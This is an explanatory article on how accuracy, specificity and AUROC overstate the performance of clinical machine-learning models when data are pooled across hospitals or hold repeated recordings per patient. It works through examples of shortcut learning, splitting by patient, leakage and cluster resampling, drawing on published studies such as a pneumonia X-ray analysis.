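# Why accuracy and specificity can mislead for clinical machine-learning models trained on data that are not independent and identically distributed

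## What accuracy and specificity measure, and what they assume about the data

Clinical machine-learning models estimate, from a patient's scan, recording or chart, whether that patient has a condition or will develop it. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes doctors already know, and the fitting procedure keeps whatever relation between inputs and outcome predicts best in those cases. To test the model, developers usually set aside a random part of the same collection before fitting, run the finished model on it and count the errors. They use those counts to calculate the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and other figures that they publish.

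Accuracy and specificity are sound estimates of future performance if the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn independently from the same unchanging population. Hospital data rarely meet these conditions. A collection may mix hospitals and scanners, include the same person several times, or reflect the effects of treatment that patients had already received. A model can then learn a relation that exists only in that collection, and the relation will also hold in held-back cases from the same collection. Accuracy and specificity can't reveal this problem because they count only whether predictions are correct, regardless of how the model made them.

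### The four cells and the measures built on them

All of these measures except one start from a table of four counts. The table compares the model's output for each patient, flagged or not flagged, with the result of a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that investigators treat as the truth. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that "reference standard" has become more common than the older term "gold standard" because of doubts about the validity of such standards. A true positive (TP) is a patient with the condition whom the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a patient with the condition whom it does not flag. A false positive (FP) is a patient without the condition whom the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is a patient without the condition whom it does not flag.

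*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper applies ADNEX to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. With the cut-off at 10%, the model flagged the 578 women whose estimated probability was 10% or more. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one.

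| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at the 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 710 / 894 = 79% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 434 / 894 = 49% |

The denominators matter most. Sensitivity is a share of the ill and specificity a share of the healthy, so each begins from a fact that nobody knows at the moment of prediction. Positive predictive value begins from the flag, which is what the doctor actually has in front of them, and for that reason Van Calster and colleagues call it more clinically relevant. Accuracy blends sensitivity and specificity in proportions that prevalence sets:

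Accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy also counts every error as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. The 10% cut-off for ADNEX implies that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each one that removes a cancer. By that standard, 164 false positives against 414 true positives is a good result, and an accuracy of 79% understates it. When a condition is rare, accuracy can instead make a model look better than it is. If 2% of patients are ill, a program that flags nobody is 98% accurate.

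The exception to the four-cell scheme is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which needs no cut-off. Take one ill and one healthy patient at random and compare the scores that the model gives them:

AUROC = P(the ill patient scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 means a model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the cut-off. They also disagree with researchers who argue that AUROC misleads when a condition is rare, because it is meant to measure only how well a model separates ill from healthy patients. They seem right, but AUROC has a different weakness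 in pooled data, which concerns where the two patients in each pair come from.

### Independent and identically distributed

Each case consists of x, the information the model receives about a patient, and y, the outcome. Cases are identically distributed if they all follow the same probability distribution P(x, y). They are independent if knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. When both conditions hold, the probability of a collection of n cases is the product P(x₁, y₁) × P(x₂, y₂) × … × P(xₙ, yₙ).

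Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out why so much hangs on this. What a developer wants to know is the true risk of a model f, its expected loss over all the patients it will ever meet. Nobody can compute that, so the developer takes the average loss over n available cases instead:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. For held-back i.i.d. cases, the average converges to the true risk as n grows. If the model will be used on patients from a different population, the average still converges, but to the risk in the population the held-back cases came from.

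Clinical data break the assumption in two ways. Cases may depend on one another, as when one person contributes several recordings and a random split puts some in the training data and some in the test data. Cases may also come from different populations, because hospitals differ in their scanners, referral habits and proportions of ill patients. Any difference between the population a model was trained on and the population it is used on is a distribution shift, which Dockès and colleagues call "dataset shift". They list changes in a population over time, new diagnostic codes in health records and new imaging devices among the causes, but they discuss selection at greatest length. Their example is a 2017 competition to predict from CT scans who would receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. Hospital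 patients differ from this group, so a winning model might mistake signs of another disease for cancer.

Only some shifts in the data do damage. Dockès and colleagues imagine a model that estimates tumour size from a CT image whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy images, the training images no longer resemble the full range, but a given image still implies the same tumour size. If they leave out patients who had a low dose, a given image implies a different size in the training data than in the clinic. P(x), the distribution of images, changes in both cases, but P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the image, changes only in the second. A change in P(y | x) is the dangerous kind because that is what the model has learned.

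### A rule that is right 92.5% of the time and detects no disease

Suppose a developer pools X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre: of its 1,000 patients 900 are ill. Hospital B screens a general population: of its 1,000 patients 50 are ill. The images from A have some recognisable feature, say a marker in the corner, that those from B lack. The fitting procedure settles on the rule "ill if from A". (Something close to this has happened with pneumonia X-rays.)

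| | Ill, flagged (TP) | Ill, missed (FN) | Healthy, flagged (FP) | Healthy, unflagged (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Pooled | 900 | 50 | 100 | 950 |

On the pooled data, the rule performs better than many published models. It classifies 1,850 of 2,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 92.5%. Its sensitivity is 94.7% (900/950) and its specificity is 90.5% (950/1,050).

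The rule is useless within either hospital because it gives every patient there the same result. It flags everyone in A, so its specificity there is 0%, and no one in B, so its sensitivity there is 0%. At a new hospital where the images look like A's and 5% of patients are ill, the rule would flag everyone, so its accuracy would be 5% and its specificity 0%.

AUROC is also misleading here, because it is 0.926 on the pooled data but 0.5 within each hospital. The pooled data contain 950 × 1,050 = 997,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 855,000 pairs, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the rule ranks them correctly. In 5,000 pairs, the ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, and the rule ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 137,500, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score, so each pair counts as half correct. The AUROC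 is therefore 923,750 / 997,500 = 0.926. About 86% of the pairs compare patients from different hospitals, and the marker alone determines how the rule ranks them.

A model that infers illness from the marker has learned a shortcut, which is a relation that predicts the label in the data at hand but fails when the circumstances that produced it change. Shortcuts are also called spurious correlations or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that groups that use different names mostly cite only their own literature, although they have the same goal.

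### Why the pooled specificity came out at 90.5%

Let h_A and h_B be the numbers of healthy patients at the two hospitals, and u_A and u_B the numbers of those whom the model leaves unflagged. Specificity at A is u_A/h_A, and likewise for B. Pooling adds the counts:

Pooled specificity = (u_A + u_B) / (h_A + h_B)

Since u_A = h_A × specificity at A, and the same holds at B, this becomes

Pooled specificity = w_A × specificity at A + w_B × specificity at B

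where w_A = h_A / (h_A + h_B) is A's share of all the healthy patients, and w_B is B's. With more sites the sum just gets longer. In the example w_A is 100/1,050 and w_B is 950/1,050, so the pooled specificity is 0.095 × 0% + 0.905 × 100% = 90.5%. This number is simply the share of the healthy patients who happened to come from B. Sensitivity works the same way, with weights taken from the ill patients: 900/950 × 100% + 50/950 × 0% = 94.7%.

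The common teaching that specificity does not depend on prevalence is partly true, because the formula for specificity does not include the number of ill patients. Two variations on the example show the extent to which it holds.

Removing nine in ten of the ill patients at each hospital leaves 90 at A and 5 at B, and lowers prevalence in the pool from 47.5% to 8.3%. The healthy patients are the same, so specificity stays at 90.5%. Sensitivity also stays the same, at 94.7%, because the ill patients are still divided between the hospitals in the same proportion.

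If prevalence in the pool stays at 47.5% but the illness is spread evenly, each hospital has 475 ill and 525 healthy patients. Half of the healthy patients then come from A, and specificity, sensitivity and accuracy all fall to 50%.

Specificity is therefore unaffected by prevalence only if the mix of healthy patients stays the same and the model treats each kind of healthy patient as it did before. Teaching articles tend to omit these conditions. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for instance, describes sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, as generally considered stable for a given test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the problem to how sensitivity is defined, as the proportion of positive results among "individuals who have" the disease, without specifying which population those individuals belong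 to.

Healthy patients can be grouped by more than site. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* cites much evidence that specificity varies with the other diagnoses and conditions of people who lack the target disease. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 women who had both a cervical smear and a closer examination of the cervix. They found that the smear's sensitivity or specificity changed with the study setting, the woman's age and the result of her human papillomavirus test. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher. They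 doubt that prevalence itself is the cause, and suspect that differences between patients affect both prevalence and specificity.

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) show by simulation that such differences can change sensitivity and specificity without any shortcut. Many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at or above 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures that value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. If the whole population shifts towards the threshold, more people have the disease, but more of the healthy people are also close to it, so specificity drops. In the simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by as much as 30% for this reason alone. Even a sound model's specificity will therefore vary from one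 hospital to the next. With a shortcut, the drop can be much larger, from 90% to zero.

### Why a random split does not reveal the shortcut

The developer of the two-hospital rule could follow standard practice and still not discover its flaw. Suppose she holds back a random fifth of the data as an internal test set, meaning test cases from the same collection as the training data. She gets about 200 patients from A, of whom about 180 are ill, and about 200 from B, of whom about 10 are ill. The rule classifies 180 + 190 = 370 of the 400 correctly, which is again 92.5%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If she collects ten times as many patients from the same two hospitals, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, but the expected accuracy is still 92.5%. Dockès and colleagues state that more data from the same sources will not correct a systematic bias.

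Shuffling guarantees that the held-back cases follow the same distribution as the training cases, whatever the collection contains. Here, half the patients come from a hospital where 90% are ill and half from a hospital where 5% are, so 92.5% is a correct estimate of the rule's accuracy on further patients from that mixture. It does not estimate the rule's accuracy at a third hospital, because no patient from there could have been in the test set.

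In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were placed elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. The original pictures could be classified correctly by at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures of the original kind cannot distinguish these rules, however many pictures are used, and nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule.

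The problem gets worse when developers use the held-back cases to choose between models. Suppose a competing model detects the disease itself, with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity at every hospital. Its accuracy would be 85% on both the pooled data and the new hospital's data. But on the held-back cases, its accuracy would be 7.5 percentage points lower than that of the two-hospital rule, so the developer would discard it. More generally, Delzer and Bender explain that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy remains high through model selection and final evaluation.

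An external test set, with cases from a hospital, period or population that supplied no training data, might break the link between marker and disease. Most models are never tested on one. *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a systematic review, found 162 models, of which 38 had no reported validation, 91 had only internal validation, and 33 had external validation. The most common internal method was a random split. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend treating figures without rigorous external validation as upper bounds under idealised conditions.

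Internal validation routinely overstates how well models perform on external patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that the AUROC of models used in intensive care often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on external patients. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* studied respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, training models on six hospitals at a time and testing them on the seventh. The average AUROC across pathogens dropped from 0.770 under internal validation to 0.684, although all seven hospitals shared a surveillance protocol and a laboratory workflow. Such drops do not prove that the models had learned shortcuts, because differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges and coding habits can also lower the AUROC of a sound model.

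A bad model can also score well on an external test set. Dockès and colleagues call such testing "no silver bullet", because independently collected datasets often have the same recruitment biases. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit in one place, they are probably hard to recruit in another. Suppose the two-hospital rule is tested at an outside hospital whose images look like B's and where 5% of patients are ill. It flags nobody, so its accuracy rises to 95% and its specificity to 100%, but it misses every ill patient.

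### The base-rate problem is a different one

People who know that medical tests can mislead usually have another difficulty in mind. When a condition is rare, most positive results are false even if the test is good. Positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

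If a model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients at 50% prevalence, it flags 475 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Of its 525 flags, 475 are correct, a positive predictive value of 90.5%. At 2% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 19 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 19 of its 117 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 16.2%.

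The model's sensitivity and specificity stay at 95% and 90% in this calculation, so a hospital that knows its own prevalence can work out the 16.2% positive predictive value before testing any patients. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) took this approach to latent tuberculosis in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, varying prevalence while holding the sensitivity and specificity of two tests fixed.

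The correction is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used in it. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a family doctor who wants to use a test for bacterial infection where about 10% of patients have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At 10% prevalence, these give a positive predictive value of 78%. Another study tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which give a positive predictive value of 50%. Both calculations use the same prevalence, and the difference between their results comes entirely from who took part in the studies.

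The gap between expected and actual performance can be far wider when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the new hospital, with A-like images and 5% prevalence, estimates performance from its own prevalence and the two-hospital rule's pooled sensitivity of 94.7% and specificity of 90.5%. It will expect an accuracy of 90.7% and a positive predictive value of 34.4%, but both will be 5%. The hospital used the correct prevalence, but the rule's specificity there is 0% rather than 90.5%.

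## Repeated recordings from the same patients

The two-hospital rule relied on a marker shared by a thousand X-rays. Datasets with several recordings per person contain much more specific markers, because voices, gaits and brain waves differ between people and stay fairly steady within one person. If a person's diagnosis is the same on all their recordings, a model that can identify the person can predict the diagnosis from the label on their other recordings, without detecting any sign of the disease.

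*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains this with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor predictor of disease in this example, and a model tested on a fifth person will be right about half the time. But suppose each person contributes ten recordings and the model is trained on nine from the slow healthy walker. The tenth is easy to classify because everyone in the training data who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. Accuracy on such held-back recordings is 100%.

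*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) shows the same effect in real recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers used 8,267 two-second segments from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression. A model trained only to recognise people reached an AUROC of 1.000 for depression once they replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis. A model trained on the diagnoses scored 0.9996 on new segments from familiar people and 0.939 on unfamiliar people. Although 0.939 is still high, the model ranks 6.1% of pairs wrongly for unfamiliar people, compared with 0.04% for familiar people.

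### Splitting by recording and splitting by person

Suppose a dataset has ten recordings from each of 100 people. A developer who splits by recording shuffles all 1,000 recordings and holds back 200 for testing. For each test recording, about seven of the same person's other nine recordings are in the training data, and the chance that none are is roughly one in two million. A developer who splits by person randomly picks 20 people and holds back all their recordings. Both developers train on 800 recordings and test on 200, so readers can't tell which method was used if a paper mentions only an "80/20 split".

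The same choice arises in cross-validation, where the developer divides the data into several parts, called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing. The developer can divide the data by recording or by person.

Splitting by person also requires knowing which recordings belong to each person. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* (2026) describes a dataset whose folders for patients and controls reuse the same identifiers. In another dataset, Ugail and colleagues found that rounding during a file export had merged 70 participants into 39.

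Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on a public dataset of 30 people who carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed up and down stairs. The dataset has 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. When they split by record, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 folds. Splitting by record presumably lowered the error because the model had already seen how each person sits and climbs. The model could not simply recall a label for each person, because a person's identity doesn't determine whether they are sitting or climbing.

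They then simulated a diagnosis, so that they could compare both estimates with the true error. Each simulated feature was a sum:

value = 0.5 × disease + b × person + c × occasion + 0.1 × common term

The disease term is +1 for ill people and −1 for healthy ones. The person term is a random number that stays the same across one person's recordings, and the occasion term changes with every recording. Saeb and colleagues varied b and c from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32, with 100 recordings per person. They measured each trained model's true error on ten newly simulated people. Splitting by person gave estimates close to the true error, while splitting by record gave estimates far below it. With few people, a larger b made the model much worse on new people but left its record-wise error almost unchanged. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became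 harder to tell apart, but it didn't disappear.

One literature review covered 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) split their data by record rather than by person. The median error rate was 5.6% in papers that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. The papers studied different conditions, so the splitting method may not explain the whole difference. The two groups of papers received about the same number of citations.

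### Little's objection

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains separate statements by Saeb and colleagues and by two reviewers of their paper. One reviewer, Max Little, objected that splitting by person can misestimate error. In his model, each recording is generated by picking a person at random and then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. The recordings cluster by person but are still i.i.d., so a random split by recording is valid. A split by person puts different clusters in the training and test data, which are then no longer identically distributed. The trained model may also perform badly because the split removed part of the pattern it needed to learn.

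To support this, Little examined one feature of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, while successive recordings from the same person had an average absolute correlation of only 0.06.

He also argued that the underlying problem is confounding, which no way of splitting the data removes. If all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones, a model can detect age instead of illness and still perform well on new people. Worse, readers may trust the result because the developer followed the prescribed method. He suggested trying both splits, treating an unexpected gap between their results as a warning, and then correcting the confounding.

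Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic model will be used on new people, so it must be tested on new people. In a small group, they wrote, splitting by record would let a model diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. They conceded that splitting by person isn't conservative enough either, since developers who adjust a model after seeing its test results use the test data indirectly. But they still objected to splitting by record, and suggested that start-ups built on the resulting models would lose value.

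Saeb and colleagues seem right about the error to expect with new patients. Little's recordings are i.i.d. only if future recordings come from the same people, and a clinic sees other people. His correlation of 0.06 doesn't settle the matter, because it measures whether a recording above a person's own average tends to be followed by another above it. Someone with a distinctive and very steady voice could score zero on this measure, even though any one of their recordings would be enough to identify the rest. Little is right about confounding, and the reply doesn't really address his argument.

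Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, later used the voice collection from which Little took his example to predict the severity of Parkinson's symptoms. It contains 5,875 recordings from 42 people. They measured R², the share of variation in severity that a model explains, which is zero for a model that always predicts the average. R² was 0.105 when they split the data by recording and −0.037 when they split it by person, so for new people the model did no better than always predicting the average. Its predictions depended mostly on age, which differs between people but hardly within one person's recordings. A more flexible model did even worse, at −0.483. A clinic using the model on new patients would get poor predictions, even if the reason may be, as Little could argue, that 42 people are too few to learn from.

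Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, held that the intended use should decide the split. If the model will diagnose people it has never met, all of a person's recordings belong on one side. If it will follow a known patient, the developer should train on earlier recordings and test on later ones. A random split by recording suits neither purpose, because it lets the model learn from a patient's future. (For use at a new hospital, whole hospitals have to be held back.)

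*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) suggests that splitting by record might suit diagnosis at a given clinical encounter and that splitting by person suits prognosis. This is nearly the reverse of what Saeb and colleagues recommend. Splitting by record would make sense for diagnosis only if the hospital already had labelled records from the patient being diagnosed.

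### Voices and tissue slides

Parkinson's disease affects speech, and many developers have tried to detect it from recordings of a sustained vowel. Ge, Lueck and colleagues re-examined published models on two such datasets in *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?* (2023). They defined three "inflationary effects", properties of medical data that let a model fit its training cases without learning the task. Removing each effect lowered the measured accuracy, and removing all three cut performance by up to 30%. However, removing them improved performance on a more realistic test set, so the effects had made the models worse as well as inflating their measured accuracy.

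That 30% is the combined result of three effects. Datta and Miranda Soberanis isolated the effect of how the data were split, using a well-known set of 195 voice recordings from 24 people with Parkinson's and 8 without. They kept the type of model, the weighting of the two groups and the number of folds the same. AUROC was 0.892 when they split by recording and 0.693 when they split by person. The lower figure is still above the 0.5 expected by chance, and they call the published result inflated rather than spurious.

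Earlier work on the same recordings reported an accuracy of about 91%. In *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech* (2021), the average of sensitivity and specificity was 67.3% in cross-validation and 66.3% on a further set of recordings. Uncontrolled telephone recordings are harder to classify, so how the data were split can't account for the whole difference.

Images raise the same problem when developers cut them into pieces. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) took 110 slides of lung cancer tissue, which are too large to process whole, and cut 200 patches from each. They trained a neural network to distinguish two growth patterns in the patches, once with the patches scattered at random across the training, validation and test sets and once with each patient's patches kept in one set. Scattering the patches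 raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 21.8%. Patches from one patient can share features unrelated to the growth pattern. They trained each network only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Developers can also create the dependence themselves. To balance a dataset, they often oversample, which means copying cases from the smaller group. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. Maleki and colleagues found that oversampling before the split raised the F1 score for predicting head and neck cancer recurrence by 71.2%, in a dataset with only 24 recurrences. Making altered versions of tissue images before the split raised the F1 score by 46.0%.

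Choosing the most predictive features before splitting the data also leaks information, even with one record per person. Maleki and colleagues found that this raised measured performance by only 5.0%. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found a much larger gain in blood samples from 59 people, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. AUROC was 0.998 when they chose 50 measurements using everyone's diagnosis and 0.711 when they chose them using only the training folds.

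### How common the fault still is

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) states the well-known rule that each patient's images should appear in only one of the training and test sets. Recent counts of how many studies follow this rule are narrower in scope than the one by Saeb and colleagues. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) lists possible sources of leakage in 45 validations of surgical AI. Developers had mishandled hierarchies in the data, such as several images from one patient, in 26.7% of the validations, and the training and test samples were not independent in 20.0%. Some validations may have had both problems. Only 26.7% had no apparent leakage.

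Readers often cannot tell whether the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. *Breast Cancer Detection Using Infrared Thermography*, a 2025 survey, has a column for possible leakage, with a question mark for each paper that doesn't specify whether the data were split by patient. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), on appendicitis in children, finds that papers rarely give this detail, although repeated admissions and serial blood tests can easily put one child in both sets.

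Some public datasets cannot be split correctly, by patient, because they lack patient identifiers. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (2026) uses one such dataset of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, and splits it by image slice instead. The paper reports that 874 of 960 test slices (91%) had a near-duplicate in the training data, and it calls its own results an upper bound.

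Exact copies of a recording are easier to remove. For heart sounds, *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026) recommends comparing the signals themselves to find duplicates, then splitting the data by patient. Without the duplicate check, several models in the study reached 100% accuracy.

In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) collected microscopy and spectroscopy studies that report nearly 100% accuracy on thousands to hundreds of thousands of measurements from far fewer specimens. They suspect that some of these models are untrustworthy, and propose a test. The developer shuffles the diagnoses among the specimens, gives each measurement the new label of its specimen, and trains and tests the model again. If accuracy stays high with these meaningless labels, the original accuracy is no evidence that the model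 detects disease. The test has little power when there are few specimens. With three ill and three healthy patients, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05.

### False precision

Splitting by person removes one source of bias, but it leaves a second problem. Suppose the test set contains 100 healthy people with ten recordings each, none of whom supplied training data, and the model leaves 950 of the 1,000 recordings unflagged. Specificity is 95%, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of

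1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

This treats the recordings as 1,000 independent trials. But a model that wrongly flags one recording of a person will probably flag that person's other recordings as well. Let m be the number of recordings per person, σ² the variance of a single result (flagged or unflagged), and ρ the correlation between two results from the same person. The variance of one person's total is then

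mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

If the results were independent, only the first term would remain. Dividing the whole expression by mσ² gives the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of independent recordings:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten recordings per patient and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 1,000 recordings therefore carry as much information as about 122 independent ones (1,000 / 8.2). The margin of error is 3.9 percentage points instead of 1.4, so the plausible range for specificity is about 91% to 99%.

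Recording the same people more often barely improves the precision of the estimate. With 100 recordings from each of 100 people, the design effect is 80.2, so the 10,000 recordings provide about as much information as 125 independent ones. Testing 1,000 people once each would reduce the margin of error to 1.4 percentage points.

Cutting recordings into pieces has the same limit. *Pilot Study Employing a Machine Learning Approach* (2026) recorded eight people with Parkinson's and eight without, and divided 189 recordings into 777 samples to have more observations. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.8, those 777 samples would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would be 13 percentage points, although the usual formula would give 2.

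Imprecision of this kind can distort a whole literature if researchers mostly publish their better results. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a finding by Brown and colleagues that clinical speech studies with smaller samples report higher accuracy, as one would expect if researchers mostly published results that chance had inflated.

### Resampling by patient

The design effect requires a value for ρ, which developers seldom know. It is the correlation between the model's results, and it can differ from the correlation between the recordings themselves. Resampling by patient, also called the cluster bootstrap, avoids the need to estimate it. For the 100 healthy people above, the developer proceeds as follows:

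1. Draw 100 names at random from the 100, putting each name back after drawing it. Some people will come up more than once, and about 37 won't come up at all.
2. Take all ten recordings of each person drawn, and take them twice if the name came up twice.
3. Calculate specificity on these 1,000 recordings.
4. Repeat perhaps 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

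Drawing names keeps each person's results together, so the spread reflects how much specificity depends on who took part. Drawing recordings instead would break up those results and reproduce the misleading 1.4 points. The method also works for AUROC and for the difference between two figures. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used it to compare their two ways of splitting the voice recordings, and estimated a drop in AUROC of 0.200, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.330.

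If the device will give each person a single result, the developer can instead combine the results from each person's recordings, for example by majority vote, and count people rather than recordings. The usual formula then applies, with n = 100.

Resampling can't correct a biased estimate. If the developer split the data by recording, resampling gives a range around a figure that is already too high. It also can't add information about people who never took part. The voice dataset has only eight healthy participants, so every resample draws its healthy voices from those eight.

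## Pneumonia X-rays pooled from several hospitals

Splitting by patient stops a model from recognising individuals in the test set, but it doesn't stop the model from using features that all of a hospital's X-rays share. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how much difference such features can make in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network.

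Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of the difference was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also raised Mount Sinai's figure, because the software that processed its reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

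The researchers trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They used 70% of the patients at each hospital for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana images as an external test set. To imitate screening, they set the cut-off separately for each test set so that the model caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases.

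| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 21.2% | 47.6% |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.725 | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 43.2% | 61.7% |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.756 | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Both | Both, pooled | 0.931 | 70.6% | 73.2% |
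| Both | NIH | 0.733 | 23.4% | 24.3% |
| Both | Mount Sinai | 0.805 | 45.1% | 63.0% |
| Both | Indiana | 0.815 | 23.0% | 23.8% |

AUROC was significantly higher on internal patients than on external patients in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested at Indiana, which had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, too wide to rule out a large drop.

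The model trained on data from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, far higher than its AUROC at either hospital (0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai). Models trained at only one hospital ranked that hospital's patients about as well (0.750 at NIH and 0.802 at Mount Sinai), so pooling the training data hardly improved the model's ability to tell ill from healthy patients at the same hospital.

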